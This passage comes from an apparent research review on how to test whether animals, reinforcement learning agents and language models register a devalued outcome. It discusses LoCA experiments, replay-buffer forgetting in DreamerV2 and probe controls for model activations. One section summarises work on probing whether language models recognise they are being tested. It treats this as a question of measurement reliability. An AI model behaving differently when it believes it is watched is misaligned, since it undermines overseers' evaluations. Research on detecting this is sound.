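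Bouton's explanation is that animals stop paying attention to an action when its reward becomes predictable, and that a surprise restores their attention. He cites experiments in which rats could earn food by pressing a lever during a tone. Pressing became a habit if they earned food during every tone but remained goal-directed if they earned it during only half the tones, even though pressing earned food the same number of times in both cases.

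In another experiment, a single session with an unexpected food reward made habitual pressing sensitive to devaluation again. That session came before the illness, so it could not have reminded the rats of an aversion. Bouton also suggests that a surprising food may act like a change of surroundings, which can weaken a habit, as it did in Steinfeld's experiments.

A change of surroundings can therefore mislead researchers in opposite ways. Rats may not show an aversion when they are tested outside the place where they acquired it, and so appear habitual. A habit may also fail to carry over to a new place, in which case the rats appear goal-directed. Bouton and his colleagues guard against the first problem by pairing the food with illness in every chamber they use for testing.

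The effect of an unexpected meal matters most for devaluation by satiety, because researchers feed the animals just before the test. If the meal interrupts a habit, the animals will press less for the devalued food, and a consumption test will confirm that they have had enough of it. The animals are goal-directed during the test, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that they were still goal-directed at the end of training. An aversion caused by illness does not require a meal just before the test, so it might reveal a habit that the meal would have interrupted.

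The rats that Vandaele and colleagues trained with pellets pressed less after satiety but not after acquiring an aversion. The researchers suspected a general loss of hunger, but an interrupted habit could also explain this result, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

However, an unexpected meal does not always restore goal-directed control. In Vandaele's study, rats trained with sucrose remained insensitive to devaluation after a similar feeding period, so satiety does not always conceal habits.

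Bouton suggests that participants in the human experiments by de Wit and colleagues may similarly have formed habits that some feature of the procedure then interrupted. This is speculative, because no one has shown which feature might have done so.

Researchers could test whether surprise is responsible by giving animals similar meals before several ordinary training sessions, so that the meal before the test is familiar. If surprise restores goal-directed control, the animals should still respond out of habit. If they became sensitive to devaluation anyway, some other effect of feeding would have to explain the change.

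## How can devaluation fail in a reinforcement learning agent?

A reinforcement learning agent can keep working for a devalued outcome because it has encountered that outcome too few times since the change. It may also continue to learn from memories of the old value, or forget the rest of its environment while it learns the new value. In all these cases, a goal-directed agent can look insensitive to devaluation. But many artificial agents contain a learned prediction of reward, and an experimenter can often tell what went wrong by reading it.

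### One exposure too few

Suppose an agent stands between two doors. The left door leads to an outcome worth 4 and the right door to one worth 2, and the agent collects the outcome on the step after it chooses. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and going right is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a trained agent goes left.

The experimenter then reduces the left outcome to 1. The agent experiences the reduced outcome only in a separate phase that starts behind the left door, so it never chooses a door there. If the learning rate is 0.5, each exposure moves the agent's estimate halfway towards 1, from 4 to 2.5 and then to 1.75.

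Back at the doors, a perfect planner computes the value of going left from its latest estimate. An agent with stored values still has 3.6 for going left, because it hasn't taken that action since the change:

| Exposures to the reduced outcome | Estimated worth of the left outcome | Value of going left (planner) | Value of going left (stored) | Value of going right (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
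| 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

After one exposure, both agents still go left. The planner has registered only half of the loss, so it estimates the left outcome at 2.5, which is still more than the 2 available on the right. After two exposures, only the planner goes right. A null result after one exposure therefore can't show which kind of agent is being tested, but a null result after two rules out a perfect planner.

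With a learning rate of η, the estimate after n exposures is 1 + 3 × (1 − η)ⁿ, and the planner switches once this falls below 2. That takes 2 exposures if η is 0.5, 11 if it is 0.1 and 110 if it is 0.01. The number of exposures needed also depends on distance. If the right outcome were three steps further away, going right would be worth only about 1.31, and the planner in the table would need a third exposure to switch.

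If an experimenter checked only whether the estimate had fallen, the planner would pass after one exposure, which lowers the estimate by 1.5 points. The check has to establish that the left outcome is now worth less than the right one, because the devaluation test measures that contrast.

The example assumes that agents always take the door with the higher value. Many agents instead choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the difference in value. Under one common rule, softmax with a temperature of 1, the planner would go left 86% of the time before the devaluation, 61% after one exposure and 44% after two. Recording these percentages would reveal a partial devaluation that could be missed by recording only which door the agent chooses most often.

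### The LoCA experiments

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, introduced a test on much the same lines, modelled on neuroscience experiments that detect planning in people and animals. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test and applied it to more agents.

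The environment has two terminals, T1 and T2, which are places where an episode ends. T1 pays 4, T2 pays 2 and nowhere else pays anything. Around T1 is a zone that the agent cannot leave once it has entered. The experiment has three phases:

| Phase | Reward at T1 | Where training episodes start | Role in a devaluation experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Anywhere | Training |
| 2 | 1 | Only in the zone around T1 | Devaluation, with regular tests |
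| 3 | 1 | Anywhere | Reacquisition test |

In Phase 2, the agent experiences only the area around T1. At regular intervals, the experimenters freeze all learning, place the agent elsewhere in the environment and see where it goes. From most places it should now head for T2. Freezing serves the same purpose as extinction in animal experiments, but the agent can collect the outcome during the test without learning from it.

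During Phase 2 the agent keeps practising the last few steps to T1. Those steps remain sensible because the agent can't reach any other reward once it is in the zone, so only its behaviour outside the zone tests the devaluation.

Phase 1 checks that the agent learned the original task. An agent that never learned to prefer T1 could head for T2 in Phase 2 without having responded to the devaluation. This happened in Wan's study when one agent explored too little. It did well in Phase 2, but in most runs it had already been going to T2 in Phase 1. Wan and colleagues therefore make no judgement about agents that fail Phase 1. An agent with stored values can also pass Phase 1, so passing shows that an agent acts well but not that it knows where its actions lead.

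In Phase 3, learning is switched on and the agent's own routes can again end at the devalued terminal. Wan and colleagues use this phase to rule out two mundane explanations for failing Phase 2. The agent may be unable to learn the new task from any experience, or it may have stopped adjusting to any change, for instance because its learning rate shrinks over time. The reacquisition test in rats similarly shows whether lever pressing can decline at all.

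Success in Phase 3 does not show that the devaluation had worked by the end of Phase 2, because the agent gets new experience of T1. Suppose the agents in the two-door example go through the doors with learning switched on. A planner that missed the devaluation phase entirely goes left twice before it switches to the right. A planner with one earlier exposure goes left once, and an agent with stored values goes left three times. All of them soon switch, and an experimenter who did not know their learning rates could infer little from the differences.

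The original LoCA study scored agents by their speed in Phase 3. Its measure, LoCA regret, is roughly the amount of training lost before the agent reliably reaches T2. In a small grid world, a perfect planner lost no training, even when it learned its model ten times more slowly than usual, because the earlier phases gave it enough experience. Sarsa, an agent that stores action values and has no model, lost about 14,900 steps.

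An agent with a model but weak planning lost only 1,700 steps. When van Seijen and colleagues added irrelevant information that made its environment look ten times larger, the agent lost 15,700, slightly more than Sarsa, which has no model. Agents with and without a model could therefore get similar scores. Wan and colleagues abandoned the measure because many things besides planning affect how quickly an agent relearns. They test only whether the agent comes close to the best possible return in Phase 2.

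### Three planners, one success

Wan and colleagues first compared three simple model-based agents in the grid world, along with Sarsa. The agents kept separate numbers for every position, so no neural network could blur their knowledge. A quarter of the time, the environment replaced the chosen move with a random one. All three model-based agents reached the optimum in Phases 1 and 3, and they learned at similar speeds in Phase 1. Only one reached it in Phase 2:

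| Agent | What its model predicts | Which position's value it updates | Behaviour in Phase 2 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | One step ahead | A random position | Heads for T2 |
| mb-1-c | One step ahead | The current position | Mostly moves back and forth |
| mb-2-r | Two steps ahead | A random position | Mostly moves back and forth |
| Sarsa | No model | Uses direct experience only | Heads for T1 |

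The agents with a one-step model plan by updating the value of one position at a time:

V(s) ← max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward the model predicts for action a in position s, and s′ is the next position it predicts. The successful agent applies this rule to positions all over the grid, including ones it has not visited since Phase 1. The effect of the change at T1 therefore spreads outwards until every position has a correct value.

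The agent mb-1-c applies the rule only at its current position, which in Phase 2 is always inside the zone. Its model is correct, but the values of all positions outside the zone still reflect T1's old reward of 4. A hypothetical corridor with a discount factor of 0.9 shows why such an agent might wander. Before Phase 2, the entrance to the zone has a value of 4, the position just outside it 3.6, and the next two 3.24 and 2.92. Phase 2 lowers the entrance's value to 1.

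Just outside the zone, the agent now compares 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for entering with 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 for turning back, so it turns back. One step further away, it compares 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 for approaching with 0.9 × 2.92 = 2.62 for retreating, so it approaches again. Since learning is frozen during the test, it can move back and forth until time runs out.

The agent mb-2-r fails because its model takes only the first action as input, so its prediction of the second step depends on what the agent usually did next. Late in Phase 1, the agent usually headed for T1. If it now considers a step towards T2, the model tends to predict that the following step will lead back towards T1. Phase 2 doesn't correct this prediction, because the agent never leaves the zone. The agent has learned T1's value, but not how to get to T2 from most of the grid.

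Sarsa was the only agent that fully persisted, yet it earned more in Phase 2 than either of the wandering agents, because it still went to T1 and collected 1 point while they mostly collected nothing. A low return is therefore not evidence of persistence. An experimenter who counted only arrivals at T1, as animal researchers count lever presses, would wrongly class the wandering agents as goal-directed. It is safer to record separately how often the agent reaches the devalued outcome, the alternative and neither.

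These failures happen after the agent has registered the outcome's new value. Something similar may explain the result for MuZero, an agent that learns a model and searches through possible actions. Van Seijen and colleagues found that it adapted poorly in a simple task in which a car must reach one of two places on a hill. MuZero searches only a limited number of steps ahead (five in its Atari version) and relies on a stored value beyond that. According to Wan and colleagues, it learns these values from targets stored in its memory, and the targets for places outside the zone do not change during Phase 2.

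### Old memories and missing ones

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model from images with neural networks. PlaNet uses its model to search for good actions each time it acts. DreamerV2 chooses actions with a separate network, called the actor, which it trains on experience generated by the model. The agents had to move the tip of a jointed arm onto one of two targets, which served as T1 and T2.

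Both agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they sample at random for training. This helps a neural network retain what it has learned about places the agent no longer visits. But after a devaluation, the buffer still contains many records of the outcome at its old value.

The experiment therefore tested two versions of each agent. One kept all its old experience, while the other had its buffer cleared at the start of each phase and refilled with 50 episodes of random movement. Neither version of either agent adapted in Phase 2.

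To find out why, the researchers mapped the reward that DreamerV2's model predicted at each position of the arm. When the agent's old experience stayed in the buffer, the model still overestimated the reward at T1 at the end of both Phase 2 and Phase 3. When they cleared the buffer, the model predicted the reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the map were completely wrong. This was catastrophic forgetting, meaning that new training had overwritten what the network had learned about places missing from the new data.

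A later study by some of the same researchers, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), measured the overestimate. DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, where the true reward was 1. With a small buffer, which soon lost its old contents, it predicted about 1 but had forgotten the reward at T2.

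Old memories could have this effect by raising the average stored reward for T1. If a share p of the stored visits to T1 are old, that average is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. A network that predicts this average would predict 2.5 when old and new visits are equally common. Its prediction would fall below 2, the reward at T2, only when less than a third of the visits were old. With 10,000 old visits in the buffer, the agent would need more than 20,000 new ones.

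DreamerV2 still predicts 2.5 for T1, so it is in the same position as the planner after one exposure. If it remembers that T2 gives a reward of 2, heading for T1 is the right choice given what it has learned, and its persistence reflects a failed manipulation. The cleared agent has registered the devaluation but forgotten T2, so it would have no reason to go there even if it were goal-directed.

Both results are examples of a problem that Balleine and Dezfouli warn about in animals, in which a goal-directed system fails because its information is faulty. Neither result is evidence of a habit. The errors in the reward maps are large enough to explain the failures, though the rest of each agent may not have worked perfectly.

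Behaviour in Phase 3 could easily have misled the experimenters. When their old experience was kept, both agents also performed poorly in Phase 3, and DreamerV2 stayed with the worse target even after much longer training. It looked like the rats in Nelson and Killcross's experiment that kept pressing for a drink they had learned to avoid. But those rats drank less of it when it was freely available, whereas DreamerV2's model still valued T1 too highly. The version with its old experience cleared did poorly in Phase 2 and recovered in Phase 3, as an agent with an ordinary habit would, but the cause was forgetting.

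### Reading the reward model as a check

Before training, the experimenter can choose a fixed set of states that includes the devalued outcome, the alternative and a sample of ordinary places, and then compare the reward model's predictions for them before and after the devaluation. The devaluation has taken effect if the prediction for the devalued outcome has fallen far enough to reverse the agent's choice. If the other predictions have changed much, the agent may have forgotten something it needs in the test.

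Reading these numbers does not change the agent, so the experimenter can do it before the devaluation test without the risk, present when rats are given a consumption test, of changing the subject. If the agent has no explicit reward model, the experimenter would have to train a probe on the agent's internal activity or offer the agent the outcome as a choice.

A model could also predict the right reward in familiar training episodes but not in the situations that the agent meets during the test. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, checked for this in a study of DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, by measuring the gap between the rewards predicted for successful and for unrewarded steps. The gap was 0.90 in selected episodes from the original training and 0.87 in episodes produced by the agent after its behaviour had deteriorated, so the model's reward predictions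 were still accurate in the situations the agent was now reaching.

An agent's actor may not follow its reward model even when the reward model is accurate. Nijjer trained DreamerV3 on four small maze tasks in sequence, with a replay buffer that kept everything. In all three runs, the agent lost the ability to do the second task, with final scores of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 against a pass mark of 0.6. Yet the reward model still distinguished success from failure on that task as well as it had just after the agent learned it.

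Nijjer then froze the model and retrained only the actor on imagined experience. The usual reinforcement learning method did not reliably restore the skill in any of the three runs. Training the actor to imitate the most successful quarter of its own imagined attempts restored the skill in all three, so the model contained the necessary information. The study did not devalue anything and covers only three runs in small mazes, but it shows that this kind of agent's actions can fail to match its reward predictions.

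The same separation could occur after a devaluation. DreamerV2's actor doesn't compare possible futures when it chooses an action, so a change in predicted reward can't affect its choices until it is retrained. Suppose the reward model's predictions are correct, at 1 for T1 and 2 for T2, but the actor still heads for T1. This would be much closer to a habit than the failures Wan and colleagues found, because the agent would contain the relevant information without using it. But the actor might just need more training.

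*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes an agent whose policy lagged behind a changing learned reward. The study tracked the reward through training by scoring the same fixed set of transitions with every saved version. When the reward changed faster, the policy fell further behind the best available plan. A planner that searched for actions at the time of choice stayed closer to that plan.

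An experimenter can test for a delay by freezing the model after the devaluation and training the actor further on imagined experience alone. If the actor then turns towards T2, it had not yet caught up with the model. If it keeps going to T1, the result is harder to interpret, since Nijjer's experiment shows that the usual training method can fail even when the model is accurate.

### Agents that did adapt

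Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues showed that the failures of 2022 can be overcome in agents with neural networks. They made DreamerV2 and PlaNet adapt by changing which experiences the agents discard. When an ordinary buffer is full, it removes the oldest experience, wherever it came from. Their version removes the oldest experience near the new one, so repeated visits to T1 in Phase 2 replace old experiences of T1 and leave those of T2 alone.

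The agent learns what counts as a neighbourhood by first moving around at random, then training a small network to give similar codes to states one action apart and different codes to other states. In Phase 2, DreamerV2 with this buffer predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, still modelled the rest of the environment adequately and came close to the best possible return.

DreamerV2 responded to the devaluation after the researchers changed how it stored and used its memories, without changing how it chose actions. Its earlier failure is therefore unlikely to have come from an inability to act on a devalued outcome. The modified agent can also serve as a positive control, since an agent known to respond shows that the procedure can detect a response.

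Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also found that the timing of the test can determine its result. In an 8 by 8 grid, they gave a simpler agent, deep Dyna-Q, ordinary buffers of different sizes. With the two largest, the agent came close to the optimum early in Phase 2 and then got worse. The researchers suggest that for a while the buffer contained enough new experience to correct the value of T1 and enough old experience to preserve the rest. As training continued, the share of old experience fell and the agent began to forget.

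The same agent could therefore pass an early devaluation test and fail a later one. In the example with two doors, more exposure could only make the devaluation more effective, but in a neural network, too much exposure to one outcome can remove the knowledge the agent needs to choose another.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) went further and divided the model itself. Its agents sort the environment into regions with different rewards, which in these experiments were T1, T2 and everywhere else. In the more efficient design, each region has its own list of memories and its own reward predictor. When an unexpected reward appears in a region, the agent clears that region's memories and retrains only that region's predictor.

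Agents of this kind adapted faster than agents with the modified buffer. They also performed well when the researchers added random variation to the rewards and made the area around T1 slippery in Phase 2. But LoCA suits the method unusually well, because the environment has only a few distinct rewards and only one of them changes. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were easy to explore and that reaching a target took only about 25 actions.

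### Newer agents and a missing control

Stale memories remain a problem for newer agents, although the evidence from 2026 comes mainly from changes in how a simulated body moves, not in what an outcome is worth. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3 to make a two-legged figure walk and then doubled gravity. An agent that kept all its experience averaged 256 points in the later part of the test, while one that discarded most of its old experience averaged 459. When gravity rose by only half, the agent with the full memory did better, returning to about 900 points while the other levelled off at about 716.

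Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a full memory with one that held only the latest 10,000 steps:

| Change to the walking figure | Average return with full memory | Average return with recent memory only |
|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently weakened | 177 | 323 |
| Motors alternately weakened and restored | 481 | 290 |
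| No change | 936 | 735 |

The last row matters most for a devaluation experiment. Discarding old experience lowered performance by about 200 points even though nothing in the environment had changed. If an experimenter clears an agent's memory to make a devaluation work, any change in behaviour could come from the clearing. A second copy of the agent should therefore also have its memory cleared, but with the outcome's value unchanged, just as control rats receive the injection unpaired with food.

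Other recent work treats selective revision as an open problem. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 2022 LoCA results to show that an agent may learn a model and plan with it, yet fail to update one part of the model without losing others. It also cites a finding that DreamerV3 forgets much of what it learned on earlier Atari games when its memory is limited. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) studies agents that face repeated small changes in rewards or transitions, but these agents, unlike those in the LoCA experiments, are told when a change may occur.

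Failed devaluation could also be mistaken for an intrinsic goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first goal, even when those features played no part in the second. Training on a new goal does not necessarily devalue the old one, so this result alone does not show that the agents had come to pursue the old features for their own sake. If the agents rarely encountered the old features without a reward during the second stage, training would have done little to lower the value of those features, just as it did not lower the value that the agent with stored values assigned to a door it never went through.

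## Does the agent internally represent the outcome as devalued?

DreamerV2 has a separate part that predicts reward, so an experimenter can read its predictions directly. Many agents have no such part. In a language model, any information about an outcome's value is mixed into thousands of internal numbers, called activations, which change with every input. To test whether devaluation lowered the represented value of a particular outcome, an experimenter can train a probe, a simple model that estimates a quantity from these activations.

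### What a probe would have to show

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

estimated worth = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at one point in the network, w are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. To train the probe without changing the agent, the experimenter puts the agent in many situations where the worth of an outcome is already known, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until the probe's estimates match the known worth. The experimenter then tests the probe's accuracy in new situations.

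Some agents contain information about the reward they will earn. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports that a small probe on a language model's activations can predict how much reward the model will earn. According to *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), probes on a few such activations predict success better, on average, than the model's stated confidence.

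A devaluation experiment needs a probe that does something harder than predict success on a task. The probe has to show that the agent represents one particular outcome as devalued when it chooses the trained action. For the key-collecting program, that means taking the reading when the program is next to a key in the maze. A rat in a consumption test may learn the new value of sucrose only by tasting it, but the program has no chest beside the key from which it could learn the new value.

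The reading also needs two comparisons. Suppose the program has learned to pick up hammers as well, which it uses to break urns for 1 point each. The experimenter devalues chests in one copy of the program and nothing in another:

| Copy of the program | Estimated worth of chests | Estimated worth of urns | Urns minus chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chests devalued | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Nothing devalued | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

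The probe's reading for chests was 0.6 lower in the devalued copy than in the other copy, but its reading for urns was also 0.1 lower, so only 0.5 of the drop is specific to chests. Perhaps the devaluation phase made the program value everything a little less, or shifted its activations so that the probe no longer fits them well. The comparison with the other copy is necessary because the probe's readings might have been lower for chests than for urns even without devaluation.

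Experimenters can also easily train the probe on the wrong quantity. In the Q-learning example, the stored value of picking up a key remained at 0.9 after chests lost their worth, so a probe for that value would wrongly suggest that the devaluation had failed. Ordinary training situations don't separate the value of picking up a key from the value of a chest, because keys are valuable whenever chests are. Experimenters should therefore include situations in which the two values differ, such as a valuable chest far from the key. With a discount factor of 0.9, a chest worth 1 that is ten steps away makes the key worth only about 0.35.

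### Reading the prompt or learning the task

If an experimenter tells a language model that coins are now worthless, the model's activations will contain information about the word "worthless". A probe could detect this information and output a low value for coins, even if the announcement did not change how the model evaluates them.

One safeguard is to compare the probe with a simple classifier that sees only the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) also trains a probe on the input word embeddings, before the network has processed them. These comparisons can change the conclusion. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene did only modestly better than a text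 classifier before the model had reasoned, but substantially better afterwards.

The wording of the prompts can affect a probe's result more than the choice of model does. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined a common way of measuring whether language models recognise that someone is testing them. Researchers average a model's activations over prompts that announce a test, do the same for prompts that suggest ordinary use, and take the difference between the two averages. This difference is a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases across the activations. Researchers then score the model on how well the direction separates new examples of the two kinds.

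Noël presented identical tasks in 36 combinations of wordings. Across four models from one family, the correlation between score and model size was 0.94 with one combination and −0.82 with another. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Directions that carried no information about testing also reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the examples differed in superficial ways.

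An experimenter who announces a devaluation should therefore use many wordings. Some can imply the devaluation without stating it, for instance by mentioning that the only bank that exchanged coins has closed. Devaluing coins in one copy of the model and gems in another also helps. If one announcement says that coins are worthless and gems are valuable, and the other swaps the nouns, both contain the same words. A classifier that only counts words can't tell them apart, although one that uses word order still can.

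A probe may also learn the task itself, relying little on what the agent represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's activations. They also trained probes to predict a random label assigned to each word in the vocabulary, which a probe could learn only by memorising it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated rules, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about the language model than the linear probe's.

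In a devaluation experiment, the equivalent control is to shuffle the values among the outcomes and train the probe again. If the probe still does well, it can memorise which outcome has which value. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a baseline but objects to using fixed random labels, arguing that they create an unnatural task at which a pure memoriser does best.

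Training the probe on other outcomes is a more direct guard against memorising. The experimenter could train it on urns, barrels and crates of various values and then apply it to chests, whose value it could not have memorised. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses the same idea for a probe that detects errors in reasoning, leaving one type of error out of training at a time and testing whether the probe recognises it.

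A probe can also pick up other cues that correlate with value. In robot control, an attempt that has been going well for some time is likely to succeed, so a probe might just track elapsed time. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) rules this out by comparing attempts at the same task and time step. The probes still ranked successful attempts above failures, while probes with shuffled labels performed at chance.

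### Values that a probe can miss

The opposite error is to find nothing when the agent has registered the devaluation, which could easily happen if the probe is too simple. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate fully visible grids, and trained probes to read each cell's contents from its activations. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a small neural network 75.7%. Using only the linear probe, the researchers would have badly underestimated what the model had registered. But a more flexible probe can also learn more of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model, so it needs stricter controls.

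After GPT-OSS-20B had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the map probe fell from about 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a probe for the model's next action rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The activations just before the action seem to encode more about the move than about the surroundings, so a probe for the outcome's value might work better on slightly earlier activations.

A probe's readout can even depend on how the agent learned of the outcome. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed language models in text mazes where an unavoidable wind carried them to a tile worth either 15 or −15 points. In some episodes an announcement identified the tile three steps ahead, and in others the wind came without warning. The researchers extracted a valence direction, which separates good outcomes from bad ones, by taking the difference between the model's average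 activations for the two.

When the researchers fitted the direction to outcomes reported as numbers and applied it to outcomes reported in sentences, it kept at least 87% of its above-chance ability to separate good outcomes from bad ones. But when they fitted it to announced outcomes and applied it to unannounced ones, it kept only 24% to 55%, although the models had just received the same numerical report of their score.

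The outcomes used to train a probe should lose their value in the same way as the outcome in the experiment. A probe trained on outcomes that an agent was told in a message are worthless might not detect a loss of value that an agent discovered through experience, even though the agent has registered it.

*Excess Separability* (2026) treats a failed probe as weak evidence that the information is absent, since it shows only that a linear probe can't read the property at the chosen place. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the failure of every attempted probe is strong though not conclusive evidence of absence. The strength of that argument depends on whether the probes would have found the value if the agent represented it.

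### Better values and worse choices

Even an accurate probe may not match the agent's behaviour. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models make poor choices because they misjudge their options or because they fail to act on correct judgements. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

In the grid task, a model had to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 map within 24 steps. It saw only adjacent cells, but the prompt recorded everything it had discovered. The researchers scored each move by the length of the shortest route that would remain after it, treating undiscovered cells as free. They trained linear probes on 1,200 maps to predict the scores of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model produced any reasoning or action.

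The shopping task used WebShop, a simulated online store where the model had to buy a product that matched an instruction. Here the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that click and averaging the final rewards. Their probe compared two products and predicted which click had the higher value. They then checked, for the same decisions, whether the probe and the model each favoured the better action:

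| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model's choice right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shopping, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

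In the grid, the probe identified the best move almost every time, but the models chose a worse one in 34.2% to 58.3% of states. In the shopping task, they did so in 39.8% to 43.9% of states.

Part of the grid result could come from computation in the probe itself. Luo and colleagues compared the probe with a simple rule that chooses the move closest to the goal and ignores obstacles. The probe also did well where this rule fails because a detour is needed, so it was not just measuring distance. But the prompt contained the whole known map, and a linear probe trained on that map would have been a more demanding comparison. Some of the models' "worse" moves may also have been reasonable if the models predicted that undiscovered cells would be blocked. That can't explain all of them, since the smaller Qwen model went back and forth between the same moves in 81% of its attempts.

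No outcome lost its value in this study, so it did not test devaluation. The probes measured how good each action was, not how much the agent valued the outcome. The gap between what the probes measured and what the models chose is not evidence of a habit, because the models had not practised these tasks until their actions became automatic.

A probe can find the right value in an agent whose choices don't follow it. If a probe shows that the agent represents chests as having lost their value, and the agent still collects keys, a failed devaluation becomes less likely, but a habit is only one of the remaining explanations. The agent may also be bad at acting on values in general, which an experimenter can test by offering it ordinary choices between outcomes of different value. An agent that ignores value in a third of those choices would probably also ignore it in some choices involving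 a devalued outcome.

Arghal and colleagues found a result more like the one with the keys and chests. In one of their grids, the model needed a key to open a door that blocked the way to the goal, and it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Of the moves that did not follow the best route to the goal, 75% went towards the key.

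The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt explained what keys and doors were for, but they did not use a probe to test whether the model had registered that this key was useless. Its detours could reflect an attraction to keys or a failure to register that there was nothing to unlock.

They did use probes to examine mistakes in ordinary grids. They reconstructed from the activations where the model seemed to place itself and the goal, then worked out the best move on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on a mistaken map.

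Some of these matches could be coincidences, since an inaccurate reconstruction will occasionally make a bad move look good. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real map slightly better than the reconstructed one (87% versus 82.5%). The method is still useful for devaluation experiments because it lets experimenters judge an action by what the agent has registered rather than by what they have changed.

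### Testing whether the agent uses the value

A network may contain information that has no effect on what it does. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes can read a property about equally well whether or not the network's task requires it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing. To find out whether the agent uses a value, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

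In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a probe, deleted the direction it used, trained another, and continued until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common answer. A probe could originally tell where phrases began with 85% accuracy, but removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Removing information about detailed parts of speech reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it to 56%, so much, but not all, of the damage came from the number of directions deleted.

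Experimenters can also steer an agent by adding a direction to its activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Probes trained on the agent's activations predicted which squares it would later step on far better than probes trained on the board alone. In levels designed with a short and a long route, the researchers added the probe's directions to make the agent represent itself as taking the long one. The agent then took that route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when they added random directions of similar size.

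Luo and colleagues had much less success steering with their value probes. Changing the activations by the amount the probe associated with a better action hardly affected the models' preferences. Larger changes along the same direction worked in some layers, but not consistently across the two tasks.

The researchers then tried a different direction, using pairs of grid prompts that were identical except that one cell was either free or blocked. They measured how the activations changed along with the estimated values. Adding these changes shifted the models' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. Steering whole attempts this way raised the smaller Qwen model's success rate from 14% to 30%, and the other two models improved by 6 and 9 percentage points.

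Values may therefore have influenced the models' choices despite the first method's weak effect. The successful method doesn't prove that they did, because blocking a cell changes more than the value of a move. Some of the improvement may also have come from a rule that replaced moves into known obstacles with the highest-scoring valid move.

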